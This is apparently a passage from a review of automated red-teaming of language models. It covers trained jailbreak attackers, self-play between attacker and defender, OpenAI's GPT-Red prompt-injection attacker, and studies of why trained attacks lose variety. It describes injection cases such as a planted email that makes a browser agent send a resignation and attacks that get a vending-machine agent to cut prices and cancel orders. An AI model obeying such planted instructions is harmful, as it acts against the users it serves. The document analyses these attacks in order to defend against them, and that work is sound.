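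Fidelity measures how closely attacks resemble a chosen kind of text, in this case messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The team trained a small GPT-2 on these messages and used it to calculate perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text harder to predict. For each policy,

fidelity = perplexity of real messages / perplexity of attacks

and the final score is the average over policies. If real messages had a perplexity of 20 and the attacks 40, fidelity would be 0.5. The measure can penalize gibberish, but it doesn't establish that a real user would send the attack. Dull, repetitive text is also easy to predict.

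### A prompted version and a trained one

The zero-shot version of Jailbreak-Zero prompts Gemma-3-27B to act as the attacker. The model receives the policy but no suggested tactics, and writes thousands of attacks independently of one another. The target answers each attack five times, and the program keeps an attack only if the judge, Llama Guard 3, marks all five answers as unsafe. If the real target is expensive to query, a smaller open model can replace it at this stage.

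Two adjustments change what the prompted attacker writes. To increase diversity, the program shows it a successful attack and asks for one on another topic. To increase fidelity, the program mixes its token probabilities with those of a small model trained on real messages:

(1 − α) × attacker's probability + α × user model's probability

With α = 0.1, a token with a probability of 2% under the attacker and 12% under the user model ends up with 3%. Each adjustment improved the measure it targeted but lowered the attack success rate. At α = 0.2, fidelity rose from 0.475 to 0.498, but the average attack success rate fell from 21.1% to 12.6%.

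The trained version learns from the prompted version's results through DPO, the method also used to train the SEAS attacker. Each training pair contains an attack that worked all five times and one that worked at most three times, and there are usually 2,000 pairs per policy. To increase diversity, the team starts with 5,000 pairs and removes those whose successful attacks are most alike until 2,000 remain. To increase fidelity, they add pairs in which both attacks succeeded but one reads more like a real message.

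### Two attackers, neither better on everything

The table compares five versions against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained, ordinary pairs | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
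| Trained for both | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on ordinary pairs more than doubled the success rate but reduced both diversity and fidelity. The successful attacks covered fewer topics, a mild form of the familiar narrowing.

The attacker trained for diversity and the one trained for fidelity cover the same number of policies, and their success rates differ by less than two percentage points. The diversity-trained attacker finds about twice as many topics. The fidelity-trained attacker writes attacks whose perplexity is closer to that of real messages, at roughly 1.8 times as high compared with 2.3 times for the other. Someone collecting attacks for safety training would probably want the first attacker, and someone looking for failures that ordinary users might run into would want the second.

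An attacker is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The prompted version is not Pareto-optimal, because the attacker trained for both beats it in all four columns. None of the four trained versions beats another in this way. Hu and colleagues say their method achieves Pareto optimality, but the policy tests compare only versions of Jailbreak-Zero, so another group's attacker might beat all of them.

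### Policies left out of training

To test transfer to new goals, the team trained the attacker on the nine policies that the prompted version had covered, then ran it on the other five without further training. Success rose two- to fourfold on both the familiar and the new policies. With ordinary pairs, the attacker covered 13 of the 14 policies, so it must have passed the 10% mark on at least four of the five new ones.

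This gain is larger than NVIDIA's, but the test was easier in one respect. The same target and judge supplied both the training pairs and the final scores, so the attacker could reuse anything it had learned about either. But the five new policies had been the hardest for the prompted attacker, which makes the improvement more impressive.

Both projects found that too much training on familiar goals can hurt performance on new ones. Jailbreak-Zero's success on the new policies began to fall when the team used more than 3,000 pairs per policy. Training on a wider range of goals might delay this. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red, which trained on a much broader set of tasks, also works on goals it had not seen.

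### Results on fixed requests

Jailbreak-Zero's best-known results, 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, come from the prompted version, so they don't measure the effect of training. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, the attacker wrote 1,000 attacks, and two small open models answered each one five times. The program sent the best 30 attacks to the target and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. The target therefore saw at most 30 messages per request, but selecting them took 10,000 replies from the two open models.

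The same procedure scored 78% on Llama-2-7B and 100% on Llama-3-8B. It scored 83% on Llama-3 RR, a version hardened against jailbreaks, though the team had also used that model to help select the attacks. In a separate test under the policies, between 61% and 89% of the attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another when the team sent them unchanged.

Much of the method's success came from its attacker model. When the team replaced Gemma with the older Vicuna-13B, the success rate fell to 82% on GPT-4o and 30.5% on Claude 3.5. Replacing the instructions with PAIR's, which do suggest tactics, made almost no difference. PAIR itself, using Gemma and the same number of attacker queries, scored 56.5% on GPT-4o and 28% on Claude 3.5, compared with 98% and 92% for Jailbreak-Zero. This supports the evidence from PAIR's own experiments that making fresh attempts often works better than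 refining earlier ones.

Two people checked 475 replies that the automatic judge had counted as successes on the commercial models, and both considered 389 of them (82%) harmful. They confirmed at least one harmful reply for each of the 199 requests that the judge had marked as successful. This agreement is much better than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The check on Llama Guard 3, which judged the policy tests, was more lenient. Reviewers confirmed 118 of 140 successful attacks, but they required only one of an attack's five replies to be harmful, although the judge had marked all five as unsafe.

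Results on newer models varied widely:

| Target | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 14.0% |

When GPT-5 was set to medium reasoning, OpenAI's system rejected most of the messages before the model replied. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate safeguard blocked them, and left testing at that setting for future work.

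### After safety training

The team also tested whether the attacker stays useful after a developer acts on its findings. They trained the target to refuse successful attacks, retrained the attacker on new results from the hardened target, and repeated both steps. They also ran the prompted attacker against hardened targets, but never changed its weights.

| Rounds of safety training | Prompted attacker's ASR | Trained attacker's ASR | Prompted attacker's topics | Trained attacker's topics |
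|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% | 196 | 321 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% | 182 | 302 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% | 165 | 306 |

After two rounds, the trained attacker kept 81% of its original success rate and the prompted attacker kept 65%. Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps the attacker effective as the target improves. That is plausible, but they didn't test the original trained attacker, without retraining, against the hardened targets. That test would have separated the benefit of retraining from the advantage the attacker already had.

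The safety training also seems to have been weak. GFlowNet attacks almost stopped working on targets that Yun and colleagues had hardened against them, but here even the prompted attacker lost only a third of its successes over two rounds. This attacker may be harder to defend against because it writes new attacks on many subjects each time. The target may also have learned little from the refusals.

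The team also didn't harden the target with another method's attacks for comparison, so it is unclear whether Jailbreak-Zero's attacks are especially useful for defence. Its higher success rate doesn't show that they are. *PIPETTE* compared training data from RL-Hammer with data from PISmith, a trained attacker that succeeded more often and collected more attacks, and cautions that greater success in red teaming may not produce a better defender.

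## Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red, trained against defenders that also learn

Active Attacks and Jailbreak-Zero harden the target only between rounds, so within each round the attacker trains against a fixed opponent. In self-play, the attacker and the target, usually called the defender in this work, learn from the same exchanges. Training rewards the attacker for causing a failure and the defender for resisting while still doing its task. An attack that works repeatedly soon loses its value because the defender learns to resist it.

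The defender's reward has to depend on how well it does its task as well as on how well it resists attacks. Otherwise it could refuse every request, and the attacker would have nothing left to learn from.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which dates from 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe each exchange in five steps:

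1. The program gives the model a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and tells it to act as the attacker.
2. The model rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise but keep its intent, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, answers the rewrite.
4. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the rewrite is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
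5. The program updates the model's weights using the rewards for both roles.

The model reasons before it writes in either role, but its opponent sees only the finished text.

The defender's reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless reply and one for refusing only when it should. The attacker gets the opposite of both. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
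|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker scores higher when it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request than when the defender answers it, so a defender that refuses everything loses points. However, the reward also favours flatly refusing a harmful request over giving a safe, partly helpful answer, the kind OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give.

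Besides the zero-sum reward, both roles earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. The check for intent only tests whether a harmful request is still harmful and a harmless one still harmless, so a rewrite could switch to a different crime and pass.

### What the guarantee says

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches one, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt.

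The proof assumes that the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for any safe reply, including a refusal. Suppose one prompt still draws an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could hold the defender to −1 by sending that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already do at least that well. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game was not at equilibrium.

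A model that refuses every request also replies safely to every prompt, so the guarantee of safety at equilibrium is little evidence that a model is useful. The guarantee also depends on the judge, because "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe. If harm and refusal are worth one point each, as in the table, a harmful answer scores 0 when the judge mistakes the request for a harmless one, and the theorem counts that score as safe. To prevent this, the points for harm would have to outweigh the points for refusal.

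Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The attacker and defender can cycle instead. For example, if the attacker has two tactics and the defender forgets how to resist one while it learns to resist the other, the attacker switches back and forth between them and neither model settles on a strategy.

The defender also learns only from prompts the attacker actually writes. If the attacker never finds a certain jailbreak, the defender is never rewarded or penalized for its response to it. *MAGIC* (2026), which describes another attacker-defender game, therefore sets the stricter goal that the defender give the best reply to every possible prompt, not just the ones the attacker is expected to send. No training run can try every prompt, so this too describes an ideal result.

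### Safety and over-refusal

The team trained five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each run took about two to four hours on four GPUs. The main version of the method also trained the models to imitate 30,000 ordinary answers to preserve their conversational ability.

The table compares this version with a defender trained to imitate the same kind of answers on fixed prompts. For each model, the first three rows give the ASR for three sets of jailbreaks, and the last row gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered.

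| Model and test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
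| Llama-3.1-8B, DAN | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests answered | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

Self-play clearly made the models safer. The improvement of up to 95% given in the paper's abstract appears to refer to plain harmful requests in one benchmark, where Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Against jailbreaks, failure rates fell by 33% to 68% for the four models that started with their safety training intact.

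Self-play's advantage over fixed prompts is less certain. It was most consistent on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training requests. On DAN, self-play did slightly worse than fixed prompts for all four of those models. The fixed prompts also seem to have been plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so they should have been easy to improve on.

Without the imitation data, self-play had a larger advantage on the Qwen models. The 14-billion-parameter model failed on 4.0% of DAN prompts, compared with 12.2% after training on fixed prompts. But its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness dropped from 37% to 21%, which means much of the extra safety came with a loss of helpfulness in ordinary conversation.

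The team also ran three attacks that adapt to the target. PAIR's success rate on the 14-billion-weight Qwen fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. A different judge scored this test, which suggests that the defender had not simply learned to satisfy WildGuard. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, so its weaker protection in longer conversations is not surprising.

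Over-refusal was mild in most of these tests. In a separate comparison, a defence called LLM-LAT made Llama-3.1-8B safer than self-play did, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 94.8% after self-play. Private reasoning mattered a lot for Llama. When the team trained it by self-play without reasoning or the imitation data, it answered only 53% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

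### Variety, and the cost of sharing weights

Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's output. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance. RL-Hammer's attacker had misled a similar strategy judge, but Self-RedTeam does not reward its attacker for variety, so the attacker is less likely to have learned to game these measures.

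Most of this difference comes from avoiding collapse rather than adding variety. In a test on a Llama model without safety training, the untrained attacker had a diversity score of 0.83, and self-play raised it only to 0.87.

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but what it learns as defender can interfere with its attacks. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25% of the attacks in a sample from training, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's refusals to its existing tendency to refuse too much, and they accept them because their main aim is a safer defender. A developer who also wants an attacker for later tests may prefer to train two models, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which treats the finished attacker as a reusable testing tool.

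### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker to harden ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages on the user's behalf. The agent is therefore exposed to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails and websites. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to find them.

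While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

In one example, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new kind of attack and gave the updated version to all Atlas users. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

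### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains its attacker against defenders that also learn. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

Each exchange goes through these steps:

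1. The program chooses a defender and a task, such as searching the web or editing code.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data sent to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits one attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
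5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The program rewards GPT-Red if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules come from a threat model, which defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a few ordinary files, but not the files that hold the user's standing instructions. Without this limit, it could earn rewards by editing parts of the conversation that no real outsider controls. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. After a test query, it may also see the defender's full record and individual token probabilities, which is more than most outsiders would see.

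OpenAI builds these exercises from the tasks it already uses to train its models to browse, read email, call software functions and write code, so the attacker's training can expand as the models take on new kinds of work. Some exercises also let GPT-Red create images that contain planted instructions.

Revising an attack helped more here than it did for PAIR, which gained little after its first few rounds. In a test, a prompted attacker succeeded more often when it drafted attacks one after another than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The newer attacker may benefit more from revision than PAIR because it can edit files, run programs and see more of the defender's behaviour.

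### A population of defenders

In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. RL-Hammer also trains against two targets, but it gives the highest reward to attacks that work on both, which favours a single shared attack over attacks specific to each target.

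As a check, the team trained an attacker against nine defenders and then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The transferred attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had adapted them to individual defenders. This shows that one attacker can learn several specialised attacks, but not how many it knows for each defender. The defenders were frozen, so the benefit in this experiment came from having several of them, not from their learning.

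An attacker trained against a fixed defender became better at beating that defender, but worse against others and more likely to collapse. In a self-play run, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills as it gained new ones. Self-play also produced more robust defenders than training against prompted attackers, even when the prompted attackers could revise their attacks.

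The team describes GPT-Red's attacks as highly diverse, but bases this on reading them. There is no figure to compare with Self-RedTeam's tactic counts.

### Three tests of GPT-Red

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a rerun of a 2025 competition in which people planted instructions for AI agents to find. The goals and scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target was GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

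The gap reflects both training and access to the target. A prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still with the same kind of access. The team adds that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

A second test compares training with prompting more directly. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten tasks, none from GPT-Red's training, the attacker tried to make the agent leak data. Both attackers could choose the order of the tasks and use what they learned on earlier tasks in later ones. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The result is encouraging, but each attacker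 had only three runs.

The third test targeted an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, had built the agent. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

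GPT-Red developed its attacks in the simulation and then used them to achieve all three goals against the live agent. The simulation closely resembled that agent, so an outsider without such a copy would have found this harder. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested.

### Hardening GPT-5.6

Once the attacker had finished self-play, OpenAI used it to generate training material for GPT-5.6, which had not taken part in GPT-Red's main training run. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

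The results cover planted instructions, known as indirect injections, and direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. Other tests give quite different figures:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New indirect attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
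| GPT-Red's strongest indirect attacks, and datasets and types of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Indirect attacks that people wrote for the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The under-4% figure is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% for stronger injections and notes that many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 98% of the time. At a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success only 39% of the time.

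The third row covers the most demanding tests. The team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each main area and all agentic coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, so what it learned carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but it was still far from immune.

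Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. They give no over-refusal figures in the announcement, so this can't be compared with the small losses in Self-RedTeam.

### Would another attacker do better?

GPT-Red wrote nearly all the attacks in these tests. People wrote the rest, and GPT-5.6 resisted them, but they were a fixed set of older attacks that nobody had adapted to its weaknesses. A stronger test would train a new attacker from a different starting model against GPT-5.6, or give skilled people time to develop new attacks on it. Self-RedTeam's results suggest caution, since its advantage was clearest on jailbreaks from the dataset used in training and disappeared on DAN.

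Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give a more general reason to doubt that this kind of training is enough. Chat systems label each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. The team measured models' internal activations and found that the models identify a text's source largely by its style, even when the label contradicts it. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the measured confusion about the source was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

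Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work by memorising known attacks, without correcting the model's confusion about where text comes from. If so, GPT-5.6 could have learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks without getting better at tracking the source of text. GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks on unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence against pure memorisation, but GPT-Red wrote those attacks too, and they may have shared recognisable features. Comparing a model's activations before and after hardening would help settle the question, but only OpenAI can do this for GPT-5.6, because it requires access to the model's internals.

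This team is also involved in a dispute over who first found a type of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. OpenAI presented it as GPT-Red's discovery. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a second group then came forward with a very similar attack, which was part of a winning entry in a hackathon OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the group first described theirs in a blog post. The company has updated its paper to acknowledge the group's work as concurrent, but the paper doesn't give a date for GPT-Red's discovery.

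Whoever found the attack first, people found it without a training run on GPT-Red's scale, so outsiders could have exploited it. That made it worth finding early. The attacks in this family that OpenAI tested succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 4% of the time on GPT-5.6. It is less clear how well GPT-5.6 would resist an equally unfamiliar attack that GPT-Red had missed.

### Gaps in GPT-Red's training

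MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth exchange with the target, which human attackers handle easily, or at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training in both areas, and also in jailbreaks. Its results are therefore mainly evidence about prompt injections delivered in a single piece of text.

Jailbreaks need separate testing. OpenAI says that before and during GPT-5.6's preview, it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Expert and outside testers also looked for gaps.

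People still contribute to GPT-Red's work on prompt injection. In one approach, OpenAI gives it an attack that a person has found and asks for all the variations. This suits GPT-Red because it is very persistent in refining an idea but may overlook others.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found a further threat, injections that copy themselves from one simulated agent to another through emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist these injections.

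OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. Outside researchers therefore can't run it on other companies' models, check how varied its attacks are or repeat the comparison with human testers. The paper describes the training method in some detail but gives the computing power only relative to that of other OpenAI models, which is also private.

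## Two 2026 experiments on why trained attacks become alike

Smaller attackers built on open models are easier to study than GPT-Red. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one to test whether its attacks would become less varied, as Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported, and they did. Tava looked for the cause in a second experiment, also published in November 2026.

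Both experiments use Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker, Phi-4-mini as the target and the HarmBench classifier as the judge, with 16 attacks for each of 96 requests. The attacker is rewarded only for success, and its instructions include no suggested tactics.

The target, or defender, is usually trained too. After every two attacker updates, DPO trains it to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave to a successful attack. A full run has 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

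### How much variety the attackers kept

Tava measures variety by attack diversity retention. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks on each of 26 requests kept out of training. A program calculates the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, adds up these averages over the requests, and divides by the same total for the untrained attacker:

retention = trained attacker's spread / untrained attacker's spread

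A retention of 1 means that the attacks on each request differ as much as they did before training. By the end of one run, the average distance had fallen from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60. The measure compares only attacks on the same request, so variety among the requests doesn't count.

The first experiment had three runs, with a separate check of the attacker after every eight updates.

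| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ASR@1 before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR@1 after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Each attacker lost nearly 40% of its original variety while becoming far more successful. The loss came late in training. Variety first rose to 1.41 times its original level after the first update of run 1, and to 1.66 times after the second update of run 2, so someone running a very short experiment could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

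Tava had decided in advance to count attacks as narrower only if retention and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75, and only the final checks met this standard. The runs were stopped partly for budget reasons, but also just after all three had fallen below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping at such a point can make a result look firmer than it is.

Part of the loss of variety comes from the attacks getting longer. By the end, they were between 1.2 and 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. Among attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This correction for length is rough, because nearly all the later attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest group.

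Hypothetical framing also became more common, rising from 14% of the attackers' successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But at the last update, this tactic made up 79% of successes in run 1 and only 32% in run 3, although the two attackers had the same retention. Low retention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one tactic accounts for most successes.

### What GRPO does with a rare success

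GRPO gives rare successes extra weight. As Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, its formula becomes very simple when each attack either succeeds or fails:

advantage of a success = √(failures / successes)

advantage of a failure = −√(successes / failures)

With 16 attacks per request, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total for all successes |
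|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |

When only one attack on a request succeeds, training reinforces only that text, whereas four successes might reinforce four different tactics. Clipping doesn't remove the amplification of rare successes, because it limits how far training pushes each token's probability but doesn't change the advantage.

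The amplification helps an attacker learn from hard requests, but it applies equally to undeserved successes. Wang and colleagues studied models that guess the right answer to a question. For an attacker, the equivalent is a reply that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. If that reply is the only "success" in its group, the attack that produced it gets the largest possible weight.

The reverse happens when nearly every attack works, as *Beyond Variance* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. A lone failure among 15 successes gets an advantage of −3.87. So when an attacker mostly succeeds with one tactic, training pushes it strongly away from an unusual attempt that fails.

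Rare successes could explain how the narrowing starts. In the first three updates, the typical success rate was about 4%. If each attack independently had a 4% chance of succeeding, about 70% of the groups with any success would have exactly one. The attacker would then learn mainly from whichever texts happened to work first.

Groups with a single success don't explain why the narrowing continues. Tava calculated how much of the positive advantage came from these groups. In the three runs, this share fell from 47%, 66% and 45% over the first three updates to 2%, 8% and 6% over the last three, while the attacks kept becoming more alike. The early successes may still have had a lasting influence, since they helped determine what the attacker wrote later.

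### Six possible causes

The second experiment compares six explanations by what each one predicts.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to resist earlier attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Attacks narrow less against a frozen defender |
| Some attacks work better than others, regardless of training | Attacks that resemble earlier successes do better, even against a frozen defender |
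| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Successful attacks are more alike than attacks in general |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks are less varied than the rest |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Smaller updates prevent narrowing |
| The measure itself is misleading | Narrowing disappears after a correction for length, or when measured by wording |

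The second and third explanations can both be true. If some kinds of attack consistently succeeded more often than others, the reward would keep moving the attacker toward them.

Tava trained three new attackers: one against a learning defender, one against a frozen defender, and one against a learning defender at half the attacker's usual learning rate. Each iteration includes one attacker update.

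| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

### Does a learning defender keep attacks varied?

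At iteration 12, where the planned experiment ended, the learning defender seemed to make a large difference. Tava then continued all three runs, and by iteration 24 the difference had almost disappeared. The attacks narrowed even when the defender didn't change, so defender learning isn't necessary for narrowing, nor did it prevent it.

Tava concludes that the defender's updates delayed narrowing by about six iterations, which may be an overestimate. In the first experiment, which also used learning defenders, retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than in the frozen run. Retention for those attackers at update 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so 0.891 looks unusually high. All four figures are still well above 0.496, so a learning defender may slow the narrowing somewhat.

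Runs differ a lot by chance early in training. The runs with learning and frozen defenders had identical settings through iteration 2, before the first defender update, yet by then their retention differed by 0.16.

The learning defender was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps. By the later rounds it had learned to favour the preferred reply in every training pair that Tava checked, but 57% to 65% of the attacker's new training attacks still succeeded, about the same as the 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from self-play, where attacks stayed more varied, because the defender in self-play learns from every exchange.

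Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, but mainly because the attacker learned more slowly. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with the learning defender, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 at half the learning rate. Each average covers only one to four points in training.

The slower run is also evidence against large updates being the main cause, because its updates were all small and it still lost about 30% of its variety. The frozen run had by far the largest early updates and was the first to lose variety, so large updates may have made the loss start sooner.

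Tava could rule out the limit of 512 attacks per update as a cause of the similarity. The program picked those 512 at random from roughly 1,200 to 1,500 attacks with a nonzero advantage, and they were practically as varied as the full set.

### Successful attacks are more alike

To test the remaining explanations, Tava compared the successful attacks with all the valid attacks on the same requests. The average distance between successful attacks was smaller than the average distance between all valid attacks in all 72 updates of the first experiment. In the three new runs, it was between 7% and 30% smaller.

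A random selection of attacks would have about the same average distance as the full set, so the smaller number of successes doesn't by itself explain the difference. The difference was already present at the first update, when the attacks came from the untrained attacker. But the 72 comparisons are not independent, because they come from three attackers that changed gradually.

Tava then matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed in iterations 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points more likely in later iterations. This advantage was about the same in all three runs up to iteration 12, and did not clearly shrink after a defender update.

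Attackers reliably benefit from staying close to what worked before, but it's unclear why. Phi-4-mini may have a lasting weakness to certain attacks, or the judge may be more likely to count replies to those attacks as harmful. Training could also contribute, if the attacker gets better at a tactic by using it repeatedly.

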